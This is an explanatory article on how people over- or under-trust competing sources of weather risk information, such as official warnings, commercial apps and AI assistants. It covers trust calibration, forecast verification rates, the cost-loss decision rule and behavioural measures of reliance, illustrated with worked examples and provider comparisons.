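# When people over-trust or under-trust automated risk information from competing sources

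## What it means to trust a risk source too much or too little

People learn about storms, floods and other dangers from several sources at once. A national weather service, which has a legal duty to warn the public, issues official warnings. Private companies send forecasts and alerts, produced mostly by software, to people's phones. AI assistants (chatbots and AI search summaries) answer questions about the weather in ordinary language. These sources often disagree, so people have to decide how much to rely on each. Research on that decision draws on older work by psychologists and engineers on how people use automated machines, and by meteorologists on how much a forecast is worth to someone who acts on it.

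A person has planned a Saturday on a lake with friends. On Friday evening, the national weather service has a storm warning out for the next afternoon, but the person's phone app shows light rain. Cancelling would lose the deposit and annoy some friends. Going ahead could leave the group in an open boat in a squall.

The two messages may conflict less than they seem to. The *Warning Value Chain Glossary*, a reference list for people who work on weather warnings, defines a forecast as a statement of expected conditions for a particular period and area, and a public warning as a message that enables people at risk to take safety measures. *Impact-Based Forecast and Warning Services*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, describes a shift in what WMO members send out, from what the weather will be to what it will do. If the app's icon shows the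 single most likely outcome, both sources could be right, because a 30% chance of a violent storm could justify the warning while light rain remained the most likely weather.

### Trust and reliance

Definitions of trust in machines usually start from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or an automated system. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what someone does with the agent's help. A person trusts a source of risk information when they believe or feel they can depend on it, and relies on it when they use it to make decisions, such as whether to take a boat out.

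Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and people act on the intention if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it, as when an operator trusts a machine but lacks the time to switch it on, or finds that the effort outweighs the benefit. Similarly, someone may believe a storm warning but sail anyway because they would lose a large deposit, while someone who dismisses the warning may stay at home because they have a cold. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a review of 96 studies, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) remark that researchers often fail to distinguish clearly between trust and action.

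### When trust fits the source

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capability, and under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it. As an example of over-trust, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew kept relying on its navigation system after it malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. As an example of under-trust, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

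On these definitions, strong trust in a source that is nearly always right is good calibration, and lukewarm trust in it is a mistake. Some evidence suggests that trusting people can even be more watchful. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust as a machine's performance changes. So nobody can diagnose over-trust from a trust rating alone. Wischnewski and colleagues left studies that only tried to raise or lower trust out of their review, because one cannot judge whether a rise in trust was appropriate without knowing the system's ability.

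Lee and See add two refinements that matter for weather. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If tomorrow's forecast is far better than next weekend's, but a person trusts the two almost equally, that person's trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A person might sensibly trust an app for temperature but doubt it for thunderstorms, or trust it less in the kind of weather it tends to get wrong.

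So trust has to be judged against a source's reliability for this hazard, in this place, at this lead time (the interval between the message and the event). *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) shows how much that reliability can vary. It compares the main ensemble model of the European weather centre ECMWF, which uses physical equations to compute the atmosphere's future state (numerical weather prediction), with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model that learned from past weather data how the atmosphere develops. The two scored similarly on standard measures for temperature. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated farmers who must decide whether to protect a crop from frost. The AI model gave better estimates of what each decision would cost for plants that die only in severe cold, but its advantage shrank or reversed for plants that die at milder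 temperatures. In a similar exercise on heat protection, the AI model did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

The exact gaps deserve some caution, since Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions themselves and scored each model against a different record of the actual weather. But the ranking changes with the crop and the region, so there is no general answer to which source is more reliable.

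### Four outcomes and three rates

Judging a source's reliability requires a record of its past performance. Suppose a weather service has covered one district for 1,000 days and each day either issued a storm warning or issued no warning. The counts below are invented.

| | Storm | No storm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 18 hits | 42 false alarms | 60 |
| No warning | 2 misses | 938 correct silences | 940 |
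| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Three rates come out of this table, and people mix them up constantly.

- The probability of detection, or hit rate, is the share of storms for which the service warned: 18 / 20 = 90%.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no storm followed: 42 / 60 = 70%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of storm-free days on which the service warned: 42 / 980 = 4.3%.

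Meteorologists often call the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate", which is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio. The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* explicitly cautions against this. Critics and defenders of the warning service here can both cite accurate figures, because its false alarm ratio is 70% (seven in ten warnings are false alarms) while its false-positive rate is only about 4% (it issues no warning on about 96% of calm days).

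Both are true because storms are rare. With 980 calm days, even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than there are storms. If storms came on 200 days in 1,000 instead of 20, and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, the service would score 180 hits and about 34 false alarms, a false alarm ratio of 16%. If storms came on only 2 days in 1,000, the ratio would be about 96%. The forecasters are equally good at telling stormy days from calm ones in all three cases.

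The US National Weather Service aims to detect at least 72% of tornadoes and to keep its false alarm ratio at or below 71%, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Commerce Department's inspector general. Strictly, the detection figure is the average share of each tornado's track that a warning covered. The agency can therefore meet its false alarm target even if no tornado follows most of its tornado warnings.

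Forecasters can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they warn, but they will usually miss more events. This may have happened in the United States after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. The false alarm ratio fell slightly, but detection and lead time got worse. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, though they cite research consistent with a higher threshold for issuing warnings. Whether fewer false alarms are worth more misses depends on how much harm a miss does. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR gives fog at airports as a case where deliberately over-forecasting a rare event may be justified, even if it produces many false alarms.

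### When to act

In the table, a storm followed 18 of 60 warnings, which gives a probability of 30%. Deciding whether to cancel the trip also requires knowing the stakes. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* sets out the standard model for taking them into account, whose history goes back to the early twentieth century.

Suppose protection costs C, whether or not the storm comes. Without protection, a storm causes a loss L, and a calm day costs nothing. If the probability of a storm is p, then

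average expense of protecting = C

average expense of not protecting = p × L

Protecting is cheaper when C is less than p × L, which is to say when

p > C / L

Under the cost-loss rule, protection is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. In a school-closure experiment by Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, reported in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, closing costs 2 points and staying open costs 6 if a snowstorm hits. The threshold is therefore 2/6, or one third. At a storm probability of 20%, staying open costs 1.2 points on average, less than the 2 points for closing. At 50%, it costs 3 points on average, so the school should close.

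The rule assumes that the probabilities are reliable in the forecaster's sense, meaning that storms come on 40% of the occasions when the forecast probability is 40%. If they are, a school that closes whenever the chance of a storm exceeds one third will spend less over the years than it would with any other threshold, even though nearly two thirds of its closures may turn out to be unnecessary. Many people find this odd. When the ratio of cost to loss is lower, the sensible share of false alarms is even higher.

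Low ratios seem to be common. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03 should act on a 5% chance of rain, which most people would hardly consider a forecast of rain.

Richardson also extends the model to protection that only partly works, where the relevant loss is the part it prevents. If closing the school saved only 4 of the 6 points, the threshold would rise from one third to one half. Some people also care about more than their long-run average. If a single large loss would ruin them, they may reasonably protect themselves at a probability below C / L. Richardson thinks most users are probably averse to risk in this way.

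Two people can therefore trust a source equally and rightly do different things. Suppose both have seen the storm warning and put the chance of a storm at 30%, as the record justifies. For the boat party, cancelling is a loss of 2 and a squall on open water is a loss of 40, so the threshold for cancelling is 5% and they should stay ashore. A neighbour has planned a walk between two villages. Cancelling the walk is also a loss of 2, but a soaking is a loss of only 4, so the threshold is 50% and the neighbour should go. An observer who saw only the neighbour setting out under a storm warning might wrongly conclude that the neighbour trusted it too little.

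The issuer of a plain warning sets one threshold for everyone, even though users need different ones. Richardson shows how this can limit a forecast's value, using a yes/no forecast of rain five days ahead. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. Those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing beyond what they could have gained from knowing how often it rains. Probability forecasts for the same event helped a much wider range of users because each could choose their own threshold.

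### What a second source changes

So far we have considered one person using one source, which is also the situation Lee and See mostly had in mind. With two sources, a person can judge each fairly and still make mistakes in choosing between them or combining them.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) uses a laboratory task to model reliance. Participants searched an aerial image for a target and could ask either of two helpers for a pointer. The human "commander" was always right but took five seconds to answer. The automated aid answered at once and was right 70% of the time. Knowing both helpers' speed and accuracy is not enough to choose between them, because the better choice also depends on how much time a wrong pointer wastes. If the five-second wait counts as lost time, the automated aid is faster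 on average as long as a wrong pointer wastes less than about 17 seconds (5 / 0.3). On easy images, where a wrong pointer wastes little time, a participant with well-calibrated trust would therefore get poor results by always choosing the more accurate helper.

Combining sources is harder. Of the 60 days with an official warning, 18 were stormy. Suppose the app showed a storm on 12 of those stormy days and on 6 of the 42 calm ones. The app then agreed with the warning on 18 days, and a storm came on 12 of them, or 67%. It showed only light rain on the other 42 days, and a storm came on 6 of them, or about 14%. The app therefore adds information to the warning, and a school with a one-third threshold should close when the app also shows a storm and stay open when it shows only light rain.

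For the boat party, though, 14% is still nearly three times the threshold, so the friends should cancel. Suppose one friend argues that they should go by the app because it is usually right about storms. This argument ignores the warning, which is the reason to think that Saturday is unlike most days. Its premise may still be accurate, since a storm came on only 2% of the 1,000 days, and the share would be even lower on days when an app of any skill showed light rain. The friend's trust in the app fits its record, and perhaps so does the friend's trust in the weather service, but the friend has combined the two sources wrongly.

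## How over-trust and under-trust are measured

To detect the friend's mistake, a researcher has to know what each source predicted, what the weather turned out to be, and what the friend decided. Many studies collect only a trust rating.

### Why a rating is not enough

Someone who rates their trust in a weather app at 6 out of 7 probably over-trusts it if it misses half of all storms, and may under-trust it if it misses one in a hundred.

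Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. In these papers, the most common way to test whether trust was appropriate was to vary a system's reliability and see whether people's trust ratings changed with it. In one experiment, participants used systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. If ratings rise with reliability, trust is changing in the right direction, but the ratings can't show whether its level is right, because nobody knows which point on a seven-point scale corresponds to 80% reliability. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that someone who has low trust in a nearly perfect system, and slightly higher but still low trust in a perfect one, has adjusted in the right direction but still trusts both too little.

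Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to state their belief in the same units as the service's record. If storms follow 30% of a service's warnings, a researcher can ask how many of the next ten warnings a storm will follow, and compare the answer with three. But even a perfect answer doesn't show what the person will do. Mehrotra and colleagues imagine a driver who doubts her satellite navigation but uses it in an unfamiliar town because she has nothing better. If the device is good, she is right to use it even though she trusts it too little.

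### Weight of advice

The oldest behavioural measure comes from experiments in which a person makes an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is

(final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say someone expects 20 mm of rain tomorrow, sees 60 mm on an app and settles on 30 mm. The weight given to the app's forecast is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.25. A person who ignores the app scores 0, and one who adopts its figure scores 1.

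Researchers need to record a person's first estimate, before the person sees the advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a final answer close to the advice may mean that the person changed their estimate a lot, or that their first estimate was already close to the advice.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* puts the typical mean weight given to advice at 0.3, so people mostly favour their own view. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. They moved their judgements 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality, so signs of quality had a modest effect.

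Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate the two parties are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the best weight on the advice is

(own error)² / [(own error)² + (adviser's error)²]

where "error" is the typical size of a miss (strictly, the root mean square). With an equally accurate adviser, the best weight is 0.5, and 0.3 is under-reliance. With an adviser whose typical error is half one's own, it is 0.8. But if the adviser's typical error is about one and a half times one's own, 0.3 is about right.

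An average weight of 0.3 could describe people who all move 30% of the way towards the advice, or a group in which three in ten adopt it outright and the rest ignore it. The average also depends on who is included. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, the mean weight was 0.51 among people who changed their portfolios and 0.41 when the 77 who changed nothing were included. The ratio becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, someone who starts at 20 mm, sees advice of 21 mm and ends at 25 mm scores 5. Researchers often drop such cases or cap the ratio at 1, and these choices can alter the result.

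### Following right and wrong advice

A storm warning is usually yes-or-no, so researchers can't measure how far people shift toward its advice. Instead, they count how often people follow advice that turns out to be right and how often they follow advice that turns out to be wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a person's first judgement (storm or no storm) differs from an app's forecast on 100 days. The app is right on 60 of those days and wrong on 40. The person switches to the app's forecast on 30 of the 60 days when it is right and on 10 of the 40 days when it is wrong.

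- Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / all right advice = 30 / 60 = 50%
- Over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice = 10 / 40 = 25%
- Discrimination = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed = 50% − 25% = 25 percentage points

This person makes both mistakes. A single figure for reliance (the person followed the app on 40 days out of 100) would hide that.

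Studies differ over whether to include days on which the person and the source agreed from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used what they call the traditional view. On that view, someone who expected a dry day, saw a dry day on the app and got soaked has over-relied on it. Ten others used a newer scheme that leaves out cases where the two agreed from the start. The newer scheme seems better to methodologists because, when the first judgement already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the same reason.

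Now compare two people, Anna and Ben, on days when their first judgement clashes with the source's. Anna follows 90% of right advice and 90% of wrong advice. Ben follows 70% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. Anna relies on the source more, but her discrimination is zero, while Ben's is 50 points. If the source is right on a share q of these days, then

Anna's share of correct answers = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

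Ben's share of correct answers = 0.7q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.1q

| Source right on | Anna correct | Ben correct | Always following the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of clashes | 58% | 74% | 60% |
| 78% of clashes | 72% | 72% | 78% |
| 90% of clashes | 82% | 71% | 90% |

Ben does better than Anna unless the source is right in more than about 78% of clashes. When the source is right 90% of the time, Ben rejects it on 35 days in 100, including 27 when it is right. His judgement is far better than Anna's, but he would do better to always follow the source. Anna never does better than she would by always following the source or always ignoring it, whichever is better.

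The relevant q is the source's accuracy when it disagrees with the person, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people judged things like skin lesions, doctored videos and hotel reviews with help from an AI system. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. It disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so it was right in only about 62% of disagreements. People adopted the AI's view in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, a discrimination of 14 points. On these pooled figures, they ended up correct in about 52% of disagreements, and would have been correct in about 62% if they had always adopted the AI's view.

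None of the ten datasets concerns weather, and the people in them had usually committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them less willing to change their minds. But the same arithmetic applies to weather forecasts. An app that is right on nearly every quiet day can be very accurate overall but much less accurate on the days when it contradicts a storm warning.

### Comparing decisions with the best available

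All these rates classify advice as right or wrong by the outcome, which is a problem when the advice is about risk. The boat party should stay ashore whenever the probability of a storm is above 5%. If 70% of official warnings are false alarms, a warning still means a 30% chance of a storm, so the party should cancel every time it gets one. But 70% of those cancellations would count as following wrong advice, so a researcher using these rates would wrongly diagnose over-reliance.

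*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing people's decisions with the best decisions possible on the same information. In the school example, the head teacher loses 2 points for closing and 6 for staying open in a storm. On the 60 days with an official warning, the app shows a storm on 18 days, of which 12 are stormy, and light rain on 42, of which 6 are stormy. On his own, the head teacher would stay open on all 60 days.

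1. Find the best fixed rule. Always closing costs 120 points and always staying open costs 108, so the baseline is 108.
2. Find the best use of all the information. Closing only when the app also shows a storm costs 36 points for closures and 36 for the six storms that get through, or 72 in total. Good use of the app is therefore worth 36 points.
3. Record what the head teacher did. Suppose he closed on 25 days, and storms came on 9 of the days he stayed open. That cost 50 + 54 = 104 points.
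4. Find the best anyone could have done with 25 closures. Closing on the 18 days when the app showed a storm, and on 7 others, would have cost 50 + 30 = 80 points.

The head teacher followed the warning on 25 days but should have followed it on 18, so he over-relied on it. The resulting reliance loss is (80 − 72) / 36, or 22% of what he could have gained. The discrimination loss, from closing the school on the wrong days, is (104 − 80) / 36, or 67%. Telling him to trust warnings less would address the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

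Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers led people to over-rely on it. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

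The benchmark is hard to compute. When every case is different, researchers can't observe how often a given combination of signals leads to a given outcome, and a benchmark fitted to the experiment's own data will perform better than any real person could, which would inflate the losses measured against it. Guo and colleagues used such a benchmark for their main results, but report that a more cautious one, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. Outside the laboratory, researchers also have to know what each person stood to lose.

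A conversation with an AI assistant may not contain a single piece of advice to score. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people question a chatbot over several turns, accept parts of its answers and often ask about matters with no agreed right answer. It suggests looking at outcomes instead: a person over-relies if they rely on the assistant and don't get the result they wanted. This may be the best measure available for career advice. For weather it seems worse than scoring the advice, because someone who acts sensibly on a well-founded 10% chance of a storm, and is unlucky, would count as over-relying. The paper's other proposals suit weather better, such as planting errors in an assistant's answers and recording whether people check the sources.

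### Measuring reliance on two sources

With two sources, the obvious measure is how often a person sides with the better one when they disagree, where "better" can mean either having the better overall record or being right on that occasion. Suppose a weather service and an app disagree on 50 days, and the service is right on 35 of them and the app on the other 15. One person sides with the service on 40 days and is right on 28 of them, and is also right on 3 of the 10 days they side with the app, for a total of 31. Another person sides with the service on only 30 days and is right on 27 of them, and is also right on 12 of the 20 days they side with the app, for a total of 39. A study that reports only how often people sided with the service would rank the first person higher, even though the second was right more often.

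For numerical forecasts, the weight of advice extends to two sources:

final answer = first estimate + w₁ × (source 1 − first estimate) + w₂ × (source 2 − first estimate)

Researchers can't work out both weights from a single answer. If someone starts at 20 mm, sees 60 mm from the service and 30 mm from the app, and settles on 36 mm, the weights could be 0.4 and 0, or 0.3 and 0.4. So researchers need many rounds from the same people. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment with a company's AI, a personal AI and a human expert as advisers. It finds the pair of weights that best fits all the rounds together, with neither weight below zero and their sum no greater than one. Researchers can then compare the weights with the sources' accuracy. If the service's typical error is half the app's, and their errors are independent, the service should get four times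 the app's weight.

A source is worth more if it contains information the other lacks, so accuracy isn't quite the right measure either. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier benchmark to measure this added value. The added value of a signal is the best payoff achievable with both the signal and a person's existing decisions, minus the best payoff achievable with those decisions alone. In the paper's experiment on house prices, two AI models were almost equally accurate, but one used two features that participants couldn't interpret. That model reduced participants' errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. By the same reasoning, an app that only repackages the official forecast adds nothing to it, however accurate both are.

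The method also shows how much useful information people leave unused. For videos that might be faked, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value that all the available information could have provided. People's decisions reached about 15% without the AI's help and only 30% with it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise separates the value a signal would have for someone who used it perfectly from the value people get from it.

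### What studies actually record

Of the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, nearly 40% compared people's stated trust with a system's capabilities, about 26% used behaviour alone, nearly 20% used both, and the rest were theoretical. The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed all measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, because the review excluded those that didn't. Even so, the most common measure was plain accuracy, used in 16 studies. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, so these studies are more likely to detect over-reliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or online crowd workers. That is a weakness for research on doctors, but less of one for research on storm warnings, which are meant for the general public.

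Few studies follow people for long. A third of the user studies reviewed by Mehrotra and colleagues measured trust only once, and Raees and Papangelis describe how reliance develops over time as under-explored. Research on how people respond after an error is especially limited. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) covers six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain settings. Only one deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors and then tracked their behaviour. In that study, reported trust fell modestly and reliance fell by less. Six studies are too few to show how general this is, but a researcher who had only the trust ratings from that study would have overestimated how much people adjusted their reliance.

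Many studies rely on self-reports instead of observing decisions. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in human-like machines, counted 46 studies that used only self-reports and seven that recorded behaviour. In five of those seven, people responded to hypothetical scenarios or static pictures of the machine.

Imagined scenarios let researchers study warnings without the ethical problem of exposing participants to a real hazard, and change one detail of a message while holding everything else constant. But a participant can say "I would cancel the trip" without losing a deposit or annoying friends. Researchers also usually show both forecasts on the same screen, whereas many people at home would never open the second one. Scenarios can show whether people tell good advice from bad only if participants complete many of them and each has an outcome, such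 as a storm or a calm day.

Some laboratory studies add stakes. Among the user studies that Mehrotra and colleagues examined, 46% simulated risk with points, 22% paid bonuses for performance, and only one involved a dangerous task (taking apart vehicle batteries). These researchers argue that it is hard to claim participants showed trust at all when nothing was at stake.

People may not overstate their caution equally for every source, which would distort comparisons between sources. In another of the six studies that Fike and colleagues discuss, people facing higher risks reported less trust in an AI relative to a human adviser, but their actual reliance changed less than their stated trust. Similarly, if people say in a survey that they would follow the weather service over an app when a storm threatens, their answers could exaggerate the difference in how much they would rely on each.

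## Why official warnings and commercial apps disagree, and which is more reliable

Whether people should favour a weather service over an app when a storm threatens depends on how reliable each is in a storm. This is hard to find out, partly because providers seldom predict the same thing in the same terms. *To act or not to act*, a doctoral thesis on weather warnings (Weyrich, 2020), describes a rainy day in November 2017 when four Swiss providers had warnings out for the area around Lake Lugano.

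| Provider | Predicted rain | Period | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeteoSwiss (national weather service) | up to 70 mm | 24 hours | yellow |
| SRF Meteo (national broadcaster) | 60–100 mm | 24 hours | yellow |
| Meteonews (private company) | 60–90 mm | 48 hours | orange |
| Meteocentrale (private company) | more than 100 mm | 24 hours | purple |

That day, 50 mm fell. Weyrich counts only MeteoSwiss as correct, which seems a little generous because "up to 70 mm" covers every total from 0 to 70, while SRF Meteo forecast at least 60. One day's total also can't show whether a 48-hour forecast was right, since another 10 mm on the other day would have brought Meteonews into its range.

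The providers also disagreed less than their colours suggest. If 65 mm had fallen on the first day and nothing on the next, MeteoSwiss, SRF Meteo and Meteonews would all have been right. Only Meteocentrale's prediction was incompatible with the official one.

Even if one provider had clearly done better that day, we would have learned little about which one forecasts best. Meteocentrale's warning could have been justified even if the chance of such heavy rain was below 50%, because a flood would do so much damage. The better provider can also lose by chance. If it comes closer to the truth on 60% of occasions, it loses a single comparison 40% of the time and is still behind after 25 independent comparisons about 15% of the time.

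### From observation to phone

Most forecasts start from the same public observations. *Your weather app may not be as reliable as you thought* (Digital Trends, 2019) reports that government services collect measurements from satellites, radar, balloons, buoys and aircraft, and share much of the data with one another. A gap in these data can therefore make everyone's forecasts worse at once, and an official forecast and an app may agree because both lack the same data. *Morning Poll* (2026), from ARLnow, a local news site near Washington, reported that the US National Weather Service had been launching fewer balloons and that a growing number of meteorologists thought forecasts were getting worse.

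Computer models then calculate how the atmosphere will develop. Weyrich explains that models given the same data produce different results because they differ in resolution, in how they combine observations into a starting state, and in how they approximate processes too small to compute directly. According to Our World in Data, national agencies often add finer local processing to a global model, such as the one run by the European centre ECMWF.

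Large companies combine many models. The Weather Company, which owns The Weather Channel and its app, told the Associated Press (2026) that it uses more than 100 models, and that AI combines them by learning which perform best in which conditions. Providers also correct for past errors, for example by lowering humidity if a model routinely overestimates it. Smaller companies often buy a finished forecast, and users may have little control over which provider's forecast they get. Walker (2026), in *This new Android weather app solves my biggest complaint about Pixel Weather*, complains that Pixel Weather doesn't let users choose a data provider.

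People may intervene at this point. A forecaster who has watched one model underestimate the wind for several weeks may discount it, while a forecaster at another provider follows it. Some apps, like official services, also use human forecasters' judgment. The Weather Company says that its meteorologists have the final say over its app. EverythingWeather, an app that a National Weather Service meteorologist built in a private capacity, shows forecasts that the agency's local offices have adjusted by hand. Other apps display raw model output.

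Finally, software turns the forecast into numbers and icons, and two providers can show different ones even if they expect identical weather. Bickel, Floehr and Kim compared rain forecasts from the National Weather Service and two private providers in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011). The Weather Channel gave the chance of rain for the 12 hours from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and CustomWeather gave it for the whole 24-hour day. Rain fell in about 22% of the 12-hour periods and 31% of the 24-hour ones, so two perfect forecasters would often have shown different percentages for the same day.

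Icons leave out more information. In *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, Rhodes notes that some apps, including BBC Weather, may show a single rain cloud for a whole day even when the chance of rain is 50% or less.

Many apps only relay warnings issued by others. In 2019, storm and tornado warnings in AccuWeather's free app came from the National Weather Service. The private provider meteoblue displays warnings from a European project that collects them from 37 public weather services. A user may therefore see an official warning and a commercial forecast on one screen and assume that both are the view of the app's maker. Other companies compute warnings themselves. Meteomatics' *Weather Warnings* lists automatic warnings for frost, snow, wind and other hazards, modelled on the German weather service's descriptions.

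### One gust, several colours

A provider that issues its own warnings also has to decide how bad the weather must be before it warns. Weyrich lists the wind speeds at which the four Swiss providers changed the colour of their warnings in the late 2010s. These thresholds give the following results for four possible gusts below 1,800 metres.

| Predicted gust | MeteoSwiss | SRF Meteo | Meteonews | Meteocentrale |
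| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68 km/h | green | light orange | orange | no warning |
| 95 km/h | orange | orange | red | orange |
| 105 km/h | orange | dark red | red | red |
| 125 km/h | red | dark red | violet | red |

At 105 km/h, SRF Meteo was at its highest warning level, while MeteoSwiss was at the third of its five. The same colour could also mean different things. Meteonews used orange from 65 km/h, for the lowest of its three full warning levels, while MeteoSwiss used it from 90 km/h.

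All four providers based their thresholds mainly on the same climate data but interpreted it differently. Only some allowed for local conditions or for the needs of particular users, such as the cantonal authorities. People who see different colours in different apps may therefore think the forecasts differ when the providers have only set different thresholds for an orange warning. Weyrich later ran a survey experiment on how people respond to such mismatched warnings.

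### What a false alarm costs the provider

MeteoSwiss has a legal duty to warn the authorities and the public. Its warnings can set off expensive deployments of police, fire brigades, soldiers and civil defence. According to Weyrich, its internal policy is to keep its false alarm ratio below a certain level. A private company can warn without any such obligation or consequence, so it can aim to catch more events and accept more false alarms.

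Under the cost-loss rule, both policies could be sensible, since sending out the fire brigade costs far more than moving a car into the garage after a phone alert. A company that warns more often than the weather service may therefore serve car owners well. But it would be a problem if users assumed its alerts meant the same as official ones.

People involved in issuing Swiss warnings have suspected for years that private companies warn more often and more severely. Weyrich reports this suspicion but says confirming or rejecting it was beyond the scope of the study. The study did monitor the four providers from August to November 2017, and in most cases at least one private provider issued a more severe warning than MeteoSwiss.

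That is weak evidence of over-warning. If chance alone decided which of MeteoSwiss, Meteonews and Meteocentrale issued the most severe warning, at least one of the two companies would still issue a more severe warning than MeteoSwiss two times in three. To establish over-warning, researchers would also need to know how often the predicted weather arrived.

### Accuracy on ordinary days

The most detailed comparison of public and private forecasts is the one by Bickel and colleagues. They collected almost 13 million rain forecasts for 734 American weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010 and checked them against measured rain. To score a forecast, they took the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) and squared it. They then compared each provider's average error with that of someone who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain:

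skill = 1 − (provider's average squared error / average squared error of quoting the long-run frequency)

A perfect provider scores 1, one that does only as well as quoting the long-run frequency scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. These results are for October to March.

| Days ahead | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
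| 3 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 6 | – | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 7 | – | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| 9 | – | −0.08 | −0.17 |

The National Weather Service did slightly better than The Weather Channel at forecasting one to three days ahead, and the same was true in summer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two providers' forecast periods lined up exactly only in the eastern time zone. But the Weather Service also did better in the Northeast, where the periods did line up. CustomWeather's scores are harder to compare because its forecasts covered 24 hours instead of 12.

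These forecasts are more than 15 years old, and more recent rankings tend to favour the companies. ForecastWatch, a firm that monitors forecast accuracy, says that the National Weather Service is often not the most accurate provider compared with commercial ones. Its founder, Eric Floehr, was one of the three researchers behind the older study, so he knows its results. The Weather Company (2025) calls itself the world's most accurate forecaster, citing a ForecastWatch study that it commissioned. AccuWeather makes the same claim and also cites a ForecastWatch report. More than one provider can rank first because each can choose among many periods, places and measures.

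In British tests, the ranking of weather apps depends heavily on the method. For the consumer group Which?, a meteorologist at the University of Reading compared five apps over two weeks, deducting a point for each wrong symbol and each degree of error in temperature. The Weather Channel came first and AccuWeather second, ahead of the Met Office (Britain's national weather service), Apple Weather and BBC Weather. The test covered only two places, Reading in England and Narberth in Wales, at the end of August and start of September, according to ForecastWatch's *Most Accurate Weather App Identified (Sort-of)*.

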